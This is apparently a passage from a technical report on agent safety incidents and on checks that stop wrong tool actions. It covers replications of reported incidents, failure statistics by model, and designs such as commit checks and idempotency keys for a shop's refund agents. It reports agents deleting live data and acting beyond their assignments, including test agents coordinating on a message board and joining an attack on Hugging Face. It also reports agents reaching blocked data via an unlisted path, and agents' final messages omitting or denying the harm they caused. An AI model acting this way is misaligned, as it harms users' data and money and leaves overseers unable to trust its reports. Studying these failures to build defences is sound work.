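Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, came close to doing so. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline in two versions. The incident version contains the hazard reported as the cause, and the matched control is the same except that it lacks that hazard.

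In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The bug, the freeze and the reason to run the tests stay the same. If *h* is the harm, *H* the hazard and *M* the model, the effect of the hazard is

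*τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]*.

The *do* means that the researchers set the hazard themselves instead of finding it in the world. A real company that shares one database between testing and live use may also have hastier developers and vaguer instructions, so comparing it with a more careful company wouldn't show which of these caused the harm. In the replication only the hazard differs, so a difference in harm beyond chance must come from it. If agents wiped the records just as often when the tests used a temporary database, the shared database couldn't explain the harm.

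Wang and colleagues ran each of five models at least three times per version, because a model can act differently each time. They used ordinary code to check the files, databases and payments at the end of each run and determine whether harm had occurred.

In the Replit replication, the models wiped the live records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. This difference supports the report's explanation, but results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, caused no harm in 60 repeated runs. Two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission and left the records alone.

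### How often current models repeat the mistake

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and built 108 replications covering 96 of them. The table shows how often each model caused the reported harm. In the ten wrong-target replications, the agent can act on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount.

| Model | All 108 replications | Their controls | 48 without an attacker | 10 with a wrong target |
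|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 21% |

No model acted on a wrong target in the controls. The wrong-target rates are similar across models, but each comes from only about 30 runs.

Every replication recreates a situation that had already gone wrong once, so the harm rates of 18% to 33% don't apply to ordinary tasks. Whether an agent caused harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while those between models explained 2%.

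Newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models on the same replications. It couldn't complete the rest, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but this is a low bar, since one harmful run by one model was enough to count. In the main experiment, the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32 of the 108 replications. In another 23, the models caused harm too rarely for a firm conclusion, and two had no control. The researchers then retried the 51 in which no model had caused harm and reproduced the harm in 39. For 23 of these, they needed only an older or weaker model. For example, a cryptocurrency agent's $441,000 transfer in the wrong unit happened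 again only with Llama-3.1-8B, which is better evidence of progress than of a continuing danger. The other 16 needed changes, such as more turns for the agent or a product detail that the report had left out.

Twelve cases were never reproduced, including a version of the Terraform deletion. The failure to reproduce the deletion casts little doubt on Grigorev's account, because his agent ran the command after an hour of confusion over duplicates and state files, and anyone working from a brief report has to guess at that history.

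The transcripts suggest why agents caused harm. A judge model read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read data that showed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting.

One user reported losing files after asking an agent to reorganise documents on a Mac. Apple's iCloud service can move a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder, saw no error and irreversibly deleted the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code repeated the mistake in all six of their runs. Comparing the copies with the originals wouldn't have helped, because both were empty.

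### Accidents and attacks

Of the 253 incidents, 199 met the researchers' conditions for replication, which included a confirmed report and a harmful action chosen by the agent. They fall into two large groups with very different causes. In 89, researchers had demonstrated an attack on a real product, and all but one involved an adversary. In 72, somebody suffered actual harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. (The rest came from companies' own evaluations and from reports on attack campaigns.)

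Acting on the wrong target was the root cause of 25 of the 199 incidents. It was also the most common cause among the 72 incidents that did real harm, accounting for 23 of them, just ahead of high-impact actions that nobody had to approve (21). Prompt injection caused 82 of the 199 incidents but only two of the 72 harmful ones.

These counts depend on labels assigned by models. Another model labelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels. It agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66 of them and on the cause in 55. With that many labelling errors, most cases would still be accidents, but wrong targets, which lead only narrowly, might no longer be the most common cause.

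The comparison also depends on which incidents get published. Security researchers look for attacks and publish the ones that work, whether or not anyone was harmed. People rarely publish near misses, so accidents tend to enter a catalogue only after they have done damage. But a company may never notice a successful data theft, or may keep quiet about it. The figure of 62 in 72 therefore describes publicly reported harm, and the true share could be higher or lower.

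Some of the accidents match failures that laboratory studies had isolated. In one, a user told an AI personal assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. When the assistant shortened its context to make room for a long inbox, it lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Sun and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in handoffs, where agents took forbidden actions after a summary weakened the restriction.

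### Why counts are not rates

No public source reports how many tasks agents attempted, or any other denominator for calculating an incident rate. Incidents without an attacker in Wang and colleagues' catalogue rose about sixfold, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Incidents per task would have fallen if the use of agents grew tenfold over that time, but risen if it only doubled. More attention from journalists would also raise the count, even if the agents didn't change.

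The largest catalogue devoted to agents, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. It contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. It classifies 92 as safety failures with no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. But only 38 of the 92 involve a generative AI system that acted by itself. The rest include failures of physical machines and cases where a person acted on an AI system's output.

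Kumar and colleagues show how much such figures depend on who publishes the records. Of all records of generative systems that acted, including attacks, 24% involved real harm. The share rose to 40% when the researchers left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records of fully autonomous systems and 8% of the records of systems that needed approval. This difference is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because the records of systems with approval consist almost entirely of vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which rarely have victims. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or to judge whether safeguards work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

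### Few teams and few quiet failures

Most of this evidence concerns coding agents working alone. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue and for 21 of the 25 wrong-target incidents. Systems of several agents account for eight incidents and customer-facing agents for five, none of them wrong-target incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures, but all came from users' reports about coding tools and the models behind them. They rated 326 as high or critical severity, and 170 involved data loss.

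A payments specialist with the wrong connection setting could make the same kind of mistake as the agent in the Prisma case, so the same mechanisms apply to the shop. We don't know how often they would cause harm there. A payments specialist may have only three tools, while coding agents can run almost any command. But developers often watch coding agents work, and a payments specialist may issue refunds with nobody watching.

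In the best-known incident with many agents, in July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in test environments that were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside attacker directed them, but the incident doesn't show how a system of specialists fails, because the agents were working on similar tasks rather than passing on parts of one request. They also overstepped their assignment, which is a different problem from confusing two records.

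Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step of that incident with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents asked for their key on it. In the control, the same line listed a read-only service instead, and none of the 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running. One line of configuration was therefore enough to start the coordination.

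Incident catalogues probably also miss most silent failures. People notice a missing database within minutes, but other errors can go unnoticed for months. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small test. The developer learned that it had chosen expensive ones six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of about $30. If the shop refunds the wrong Marta Weiss, she may keep the money. Only six of the 199 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue have fabrication as their root cause, although invented results are easy to find in experiments.

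### When the report is wrong

Wang and colleagues checked each of their 253 incidents against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a broadcaster investigated the loss of the finished season of a Swedish television show and attributed it to human error, although news reports had said that an AI agent deleted it.

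Reports of the four database cases have similar problems. One report in the AI Incident Database's record places the Prisma deletion in early August 2026, but Antipov had already described it on 30 July. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" but does not mention the later recovery. Early reports of a deletion tend to overstate the permanent loss because recovery takes days.

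Suppliers' statements need some caution too, since suppliers have reputations to protect. Press reports attributed an AWS outage to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had reportedly deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, because an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it.

An agent's own account of an incident is particularly unreliable. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this as a confession, but an explanation given after the event may not describe what led to the action. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49.

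## Which checks can stop a wrong action before it runs?

Agents often misreport what they have done, so it would be unwise to rely on them alone to check their next actions. Most useful checks run in ordinary code, between the model's tool call and the system it would change. Each check stops only some errors. The table lists them in the order they would apply to the shop's refund.

| Check | Refund error it stops | Refund error it lets through |
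|---|---|---|
| Argument schema | A call with no charge number | A real charge that belongs to someone else |
| Identity taken from the login | A refund of another customer's charge | The wrong charge on the right account |
| Separate credentials | A test run that pays out real money | An unjustified refund on the live service |
| Tracing arguments to a source | A guessed email address | A wrong number copied from a bad payload |
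| Confirmation by a person | Errors the person notices | Errors the person clicks past |
| Commit check | A refund that a colleague has just made | A change in facts the check doesn't test |

### Schemas and fixed vocabularies

If the payments specialist leaves out the charge number, a schema check can reject the call before it reaches the payment service. The check adds little when a model already formats its calls properly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of whether models called the right function with the right arguments. For the Llama and Mistral models, which already produced valid calls every time, forcing the output to fit the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

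A schema is more useful when it lists the permitted values. In Chethan's factory experiment, where a model invented station names, 14 of 72 calls returned the right data with free-text arguments, compared with all 72 when the arguments came from fixed lists. The lists ruled out invented names by design, but the model still had to match "the bonding station" to the code S4, and it did so every time.

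The lists came from what Chethan calls an ontology, a file that records each station's name, failure codes, certificates and place on the line. Chethan acknowledges that plain lists would probably have prevented most of the inventions. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared the full system only with having no constraints. A bare list of S1 to S6 would stop a model from writing `BOND-1`, but the model might still pick the wrong code for bonding.

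When a call contains an invalid value, Chethan's orchestrator rejects the call and returns the valid values so that the agent can try again. Writing the file took four to eight hours per industry, plus one to three days of research. A shop could write a similar file for currencies and refund reasons. Listing every customer number in a schema would be impractical, but code can check that a number exists.

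Checking a call against a typed schema doesn't stop an agent from acting on the wrong record. On GitHub's blog, Davis overstates the protection, arguing that schemas enforced by MCP validate calls before they run, which "prevents bad state from ever reaching production systems". In one of Davis's own examples, an agent can close a software issue as a duplicate of another issue, which it identifies by number. Any number fits the schema, including that of an unrelated issue. Similarly, when agents in Zhao and colleagues' retail test changed the account of a different customer with the same name, the account was real and the calls were valid.

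Typed messages help with incomplete handoffs. If the handoff to the payments specialist must contain a charge number, a charge status and a stop label, code can send back a handoff that is missing any of them. Davis also recommends a short list of allowed actions that includes "request more info" and "no action", so an unsure agent has a valid way to hold back.

### Identity from the login

To stop a refund to the wrong customer, the shop needs a customer number that the model can't change. Suppose Marta Weiss logs in to the shop's website. Ordinary code verifies her password and stores her customer number, 5102, in a session on the server. The refund tool has no argument for the customer, so the call works like this:

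1. The payments specialist calls `issue_refund` with charge 7732.
2. Code adds customer number 5102 from the session. If several shops share the software, it also adds the number of this shop, known as the tenant.
3. The database looks for a charge 7732 that belongs to customer 5102 at this shop.
4. If there is no such charge, the tool refuses.

If the account specialist had opened the other Marta's record and passed on one of her charges, the tool would block the action at step 4, even if the payments specialist didn't notice the mistake. This follows OpenAI's advice to drop arguments that code can already supply, and does so for the most important one.

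The underlying problem is an old one in computer security, the confused deputy: a program with broad permissions misuses them on behalf of someone who has fewer. The payments specialist can refund any customer, but Marta is entitled only to her own money. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should shrink each time one party delegates to another. If *C_i* is the set of actions open to the *i*-th party in the chain, the last agent can take only the actions in

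*C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ … ∩ C_n*.

Suppose Marta may receive refunds on her own charges, the orchestrator may approve up to 200 euros, and the payments specialist may refund only to cards. The specialist can then refund Marta's own charges to her card, up to 200 euros. In Tallam's tests of the core software, authority shrank correctly in every trial, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents. The closest experimental evidence is probably Zhao and colleagues' street check, which worked because the lookup tool enforced it regardless of the agent's reasoning.

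A login can't show which of Marta's charges is the duplicate. There is no login when a customer writes by email. When an employee uses the agent, the login identifies the employee rather than the customer. Code could then take the customer number from the record the employee has open, though the employee can still open the wrong record.

### Keeping test work away from live systems

The choice between the test and live payment services shouldn't depend on the model either. If the test system holds only a test key and the live system only a live key, a call from either system to the wrong service fails at login.

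The separation fails if the agent can reach another key, as happened at PocketOS. ROGUE-AI (Wang et al.) recommends keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use.

Such access can easily go unnoticed. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had let their agents run commands without approval because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. No data was lost, because both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, but nothing would have stopped the same command from deleting an important table.

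Salomon and colleagues work for a security company, and the records behind the story are confidential, so it can't be used to judge how common such cases are. Their main point doesn't depend on how common they are. A team that reviews only the two deletions will find them harmless and close the case, even though the agents can still delete live data. The lasting fault is that the agents are able to do more than they need to.

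The proposed remedies are to make live databases read-only by default, grant write access only for the task that needs it, and require separate approval before an agent changes a live database's structure. The order specialist never needs to write to the payment service, so it shouldn't have a key that allows it. The payments specialist needs live access, but its key can be limited to refunds below a set amount.

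### Rules in prompts and rules in code

A developer can write "never refund a pending charge" in the payments specialist's instructions, or make the refund tool reject any charge whose status isn't "settled". The tool applies its rule however the handoff is worded, but the model may overlook or reinterpret the written instruction, especially if a handoff describes the second charge as a formality.

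People who use agents often can't tell which kind of rule they have. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. In each, the agent or its controls did not behave as the user expected.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
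| The user treated a written instruction as enforced | 5 | An agent told to show old notes before deleting them deleted thousands of current ones |
| The user didn't know about a capability | 5 | An agent put the user's login email into saved code changes |
| An enforced control failed | 3 | The product listed 14 blocking rules as active, but the agent deleted a code branch twice |

Yan chose well-documented cases and was the only person to categorise them, so the counts aren't failure rates. The counts suggest that replacing written rules with code solves only part of the problem. In the largest group, the control worked as its developers intended but covered less than the user thought. None of the 30 reports describes anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after damage had occurred.

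A settings page is therefore weak evidence that a rule works. The shop should try to refund a pending charge on the test system through every route an agent could use, and confirm that the tool refuses each time. Salomon and colleagues likewise want teams to retest every affected configuration before considering a gap closed.

Rules in code can also be too narrow. In one of Wang and colleagues' replications, a check blocked an agent from certain paths on a parks website. When the researchers put the same data at a path the check didn't list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs. A shop that blocks card refunds on pending charges has the same gap if its agent can issue store credit instead.

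### Tracing each argument to a source

The identity check can't show whether the agent has a good reason to refund charge 7732. A provenance check looks for that reason by tracing the parts of a call to the user's request or to earlier tool results. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents such a check, called ProvenanceGuard. It examines only calls that change something, and it uses a language model for most of its judgements.

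It begins by asking whether the tool suits the current subtask. A tool that sends money, for example, doesn't suit a request to collect it. Next it examines the arguments. Let *a* be the set of arguments, *s* the subtask, and *E* the evidence in the request and earlier results. The arguments pass if

*CanAddress(a, s)* and, for every argument *p* with value *v*, some *e* in *E* satisfies *DerivedFrom(p, v, e)*.

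The arguments must suit the subtask, and each value must follow from the evidence, though it needn't be an exact copy. For example, an amount of $1,700 passes if the evidence shows that the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Text the agent is meant to write itself, such as the body of an email, is exempt. Finally, ProvenanceGuard checks whether the evidence supports any other action equally well. If it does, the request is too vague, and the agent has to ask for clarification.

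The refund's amount of 48 euros and its charge number both trace back to the same order system result, but an email address guessed from Marta's name has no source. ProvenanceGuard as built checks only actions that change something, so it would let a search using that address run and examine only the later refund.

She and her colleagues compared it with two simpler methods, each using a single prompt. In one, they asked a model directly whether the action matched the user's intent. In the other, they added the provenance questions. The figures are averages over eleven models.

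| Outcome | Direct question | Provenance questions | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed wrong actions, mostly from vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Missed wrong actions in office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Stopped justified actions (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Stopped successful office tasks (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Much of the gain comes from asking about evidence at all, since one better prompt cut missed wrong actions on vague requests by two-thirds. Splitting the question into stages helped most with vague requests and stopped far fewer successful office tasks. Stronger models benefited less. On office tasks, GPT-5 missed 7.4% of wrong actions with ProvenanceGuard and 2.3% with the direct question, but with the direct question it also stopped 45% of the successful tasks.

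Even a 13% false-alarm rate is high if errors are rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 refunds are wrong and the office-task rates apply. ProvenanceGuard would catch about 8 of the wrong refunds and stop about 129 good ones, or about 16 false alarms for each error caught. Some of those stops may be reasonable, since a task can succeed even if the request was vague. The check also takes several seconds per case, which matters little for a refund.

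More fundamentally, a value can have a source and still be wrong. If the account lookup returns only the other Marta's record, her customer number still traces back to a real tool result. If it returns both records, the final stage should find two equally justified actions and stop. ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan to identify the subtask, so a flawed plan can make a wrong action look justified.

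Ordinary code can check identifiers without a model. The orchestrator could keep a list of the charge numbers that the payment service has returned during this request, and reject any number not on it. This would stop invented numbers, though the list would have to leave out results from any source the shop doesn't trust.

### Warnings and defences in rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested whether a warning could have prevented harm in their replicated incidents. For each model, they took the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most often and changed one thing at a time. The notes in the table appeared after every tool result. In the Replit case, for example, the full warning was that running the tests would drop the production database.

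| Change | Runs with harm, range across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83–98% |
| Note that states the fact without its consequence | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The neutral note rules out the possibility that any extra text makes an agent more careful. Naming the consequence also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58% of runs when the note gave only the fact, and in 1 of 40 when it also gave the consequence. The last three rows cover fewer replications because not every incident had a rule or a safe method.

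A model can ignore a warning. In a separate test, the researchers returned to the harmful step in each failed run and let the model choose again. Even with a warning directly before the step, the model usually took it again in 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful runs and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49. Whoever writes the warning also has to know the hazard, which these researchers knew from the incident reports. The shop knows some of its own hazards, so its payment connector could add "Live service: this refund moves real money and cannot be recalled" to each result.

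Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or suppliers' fixes. The table adds up the results for the five models. For the last column, the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around the defence.

| Defence | Runs with harm | After a change of form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Limits on tools, such as spending caps and narrow credentials | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
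| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. It did well here, but it mainly addresses prompt injection, so it wouldn't stop an ordinary mistake the agent made using only the shop's own data.

The rows can't be ranked exactly, because each defence ran on different incidents, and in about half of all replications no model caused harm even without a defence. The zero for confirmation also depends on an ideal simulated user, who never got tired and approved only actions the task had asked for.

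The effect of confirmation on task completion varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence, probably because it stopped to wait or the user refused a necessary step. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without. With data-flow tracking, GPT-5.6-luna finished 18 of 27. These comparisons mix different incidents, so a company would need to measure the effect on its own tasks.

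### When should a person confirm?

Users tire of approving commands and catch fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax, which describes Anthropic's results. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89%.

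Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

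People do switch confirmations off, and a shop that asks its staff to approve every lookup will probably end up with no real approval. "Always Allow" is a particularly bad way to avoid the prompts because, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, it silently widens what the agent may do. It is better to ask less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests saving stronger warnings and extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, and showing in the prompt whether the user can undo the action.

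In the shop, an agent needs no approval to read an order, or to change a delivery note, since staff can reverse the change. It does need approval for a card refund, at least above an amount the shop is unwilling to lose. That limit should apply to the total refunded on an order, not just to each refund. If the shop asks for approval only when a single refund is above 50 euros, an agent that mistakes both charges for duplicates can refund 48 euros twice without asking anyone. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a payment split into small pieces always got through when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one.

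The wording of the approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports to uninformative prompts, which showed the command instead of its effect on the user's files. "Allow `issue_refund`?" has the same problem. "Refund 48 euros to Marta Weiss's card for charge 7732, which is still pending" gives an employee a reason to stop. Ordinary code should fill in those details from the payment service, since a prompt written by the agent would repeat the agent's mistake.

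### Checking again at the moment of writing

The order can change while a manager decides whether to approve an action, so the last check has to come after approval, when the system acts. This commit check tests whether the facts behind the action still hold.

The simplest check is a version check. Each database record has a version number that goes up whenever the record changes. Suppose charge 7732 is at version 17 when the order specialist reads it. The later instruction to the database is "mark this charge as refunded if it is still at version 17". If another agent has refunded the charge in the meantime, the record is at version 18 and the database rejects the instruction.

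Adding a note to the record also moves it to version 18, so the version check would block a valid refund. A predicate check tests only the relevant facts: "mark this charge as refunded if it is settled, nobody has refunded it, and the approval still stands". The note doesn't affect this check, which still blocks the second refund.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng and colleagues compared these checks on a real database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting a role. In the main test, they often had another program change the data after the agent read it but before the agent wrote to it. Only some of these changes made the action unsafe.

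| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block after any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The predicate check completed more tasks than no check partly because a task also counted as complete if the other program had already produced the right result. The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers used, so a shop whose records rarely change would lose far fewer refunds to a version check.

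The separate check did badly because every change happened between the check and the write. When changes happened at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the check resulted in unsafe writes, compared with up to 66% without a check. Looking up the charge immediately before refunding it therefore removes most of the risk, and combining the check and the write in one database instruction removes the rest.

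As with the customer number, the model shouldn't supply the version number used to check its own call. That number has to come from the software's record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its call, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its calls, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record.

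A predicate check catches only the problems its author thought of. The researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, and the predicate check missed all five every time. The version check stopped three of them, but both checks missed the other two, where the relevant change was in another table. In the shop, if an employee refunds Marta by bank transfer and records it only in the accounts system, the card charge record doesn't change, and either check will let a second refund through. To prevent this, the condition has to cover both records, and anyone who issues a refund has to lock the same record first so that two refunds can't start at once.

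An outside payment company makes this harder, because the shop can't check its own database and move the money in a single step. The shop could first use a predicate check to mark the charge as "refund in progress", then call the payment company. The check would block a colleague's attempt to refund the same charge, as long as every kind of refund starts by setting that mark.

The information in a refusal message affects whether an agent tries the blocked action again. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe actions by four small models and measured how often they repeated them. When the message gave only a version change and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models repeated the unsafe action after 48.2% of the blocks. The rate fell to 26.6% when the message gave the current record, to 5.2% when it also said that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition and its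 current value. "Refused: a colleague refunded charge 7732 at 10:04" is therefore a much better message than "version conflict", but the check still has to stay in place because an agent may try again anyway.

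## What should the system do once something has failed?

Some wrong actions get past every check, and no check can prevent an outage. The best response depends on the failure, because a retry that fixes one problem can make another worse.

| What has happened | Response | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| A service is briefly unavailable | Retry after increasing delays | The order system times out while listing the charges |
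| A service stays down | Open a circuit breaker and use another tool | The order system is down all afternoon, so the order specialist reads the charges from the payment service |
| The context contains false data | Restore the last trusted state | A handoff gives the amount as 84 euros instead of 48 |
| An action may or may not have gone through | Check the true state before continuing | The refund call times out |
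| A completed action was wrong | Take a compensating action | The shop has sent a return label for shoes the customer wants to keep |
| The system can't settle the matter | Report that plainly and pass it to a person | The payment service can't confirm whether it paid |

### Outages and corrupted context

For a brief outage, the usual method is exponential backoff. The connector waits one second before its second attempt, then two seconds, then four, and gives up after a set number of attempts. It also randomly varies each delay so that hundreds of waiting programs don't all retry at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that unrestricted retries add load just when a service can handle less of it, which is why the limit matters. The connector should not retry after errors that will recur, such as a rejected password.

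Ordinary code should handle these retries, because agents tend to change the call. In Kraishan's experiment, 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault, contained at least three consecutive calls to one tool after the fault, but fewer than 2% contained three identical calls in a row. Changing the arguments makes sense if an argument has been renamed, but after a timeout it can turn a correct call into a wrong one.

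A circuit breaker handles longer outages. It is code that sits between the agents and a tool and counts the tool's recent failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it "opens" and rejects further calls immediately, so agents don't spend minutes waiting for a service that is down. After a pause it lets one test call through, and it closes again if that call succeeds. While the breaker is open, the orchestrator can offer the agent another tool. This is usually safe for reading data, but for an action it can repeat something that already went through. If a card refund times out and the agent sends a bank transfer instead, the customer may receive both.

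Neither method helps when the context contains false data, which is why retries didn't repair the hidden faults in OrchestraBench. The orchestrator needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the context from before the bad data arrived. It discards everything the agents have written since, including summaries and saved notes, and reads the data again from the source.

Rerunning a task from a checkpoint has its own risks. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that replay assumes the task behaves the same way each time and does no harm when repeated. An agent may produce different output on the second run, and its tool calls may take effect twice. One proposed remedy is to log every model output and tool response, so that code can reproduce the run exactly. Another is to give a fresh agent a record of what the failed run already changed.

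A checkpoint also restores only the system's own state. It can't undo a refund, and *Agent libOS* (2026) concludes from earlier recovery systems that a local log alone can't protect outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. With those links, if a saved note about a customer turns out to be wrong, the shop can list every refund that relied on it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back changes.

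### The refund that may already have happened

At 10:05 the payments specialist calls `issue_refund` for charge 7732. The payment service sends the 48 euros, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the shop. Thirty seconds later, the connector reports a timeout.

The specialist would have received the same message if the request had never arrived, or if the service were still working on it. If the specialist calls the tool again, the service treats this as a new request and pays another 48 euros. Some services refuse to refund more than the original charge, but that limit doesn't cover store credit or a bank transfer. If the specialist never retries, a customer whose request was lost gets nothing.

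*Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (2026) proves that no recovery rule can always avoid both mistakes if it consults only the sender's records. The two situations look identical from the shop's side, so the missing information has to come from the payment service.

An idempotency key makes that possible. Idempotency means that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once, and the key is a unique label for one operation. The refund then works like this:

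1. Before the first call, code creates a key for this refund and saves it with the charge number, the amount and the status "started".
2. Code sends the key with the call. The payment service pays and stores the key with the receipt.
3. After the timeout, code changes the status to "unknown" and sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key, pays nothing and returns the original receipt. If the first request never arrived, the service has no such key and pays now.

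The service also has to handle duplicates that arrive during the first request and requests that reuse a key with different content. The design in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) makes the duplicate wait until the first request finishes, and refuses the request with different content. So a retry that changes the amount to 96 euros fails instead of paying the difference.

If the shop's own software crashes, a replacement process can find the unfinished refund and continue with the same key, as long as the key was saved before the call. *Nexus* (2026) tested this kind of recovery by killing an agent just after an outside service had saved the third of six stages. Without a journal of completed work, the restarted agent ran the earlier stages again. With a journal that paused recovery at the stage whose result was unknown, the service still held exactly three entries until a person or program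 chose to continue. If the service recognises keys, it can return the existing receipt, so the task doesn't have to pause.

Code can compute the key from the agent, the action, its content and a time period, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) does. This is safe only if every attempt gets the same key. If the model rewords the reason for a refund, or the retry falls in the next time period, recomputing the key gives a different one and the customer gets a second payment. Computing the key once and storing it for retries is safer. Keys can also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps them for 24 hours by default, so a Monday retry of a Friday refund would count as a new refund.

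The model shouldn't choose the key either, because a payment shouldn't depend on how a key is described. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the tool described the extra key as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the description was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. The test covered only four synthetic software tasks.

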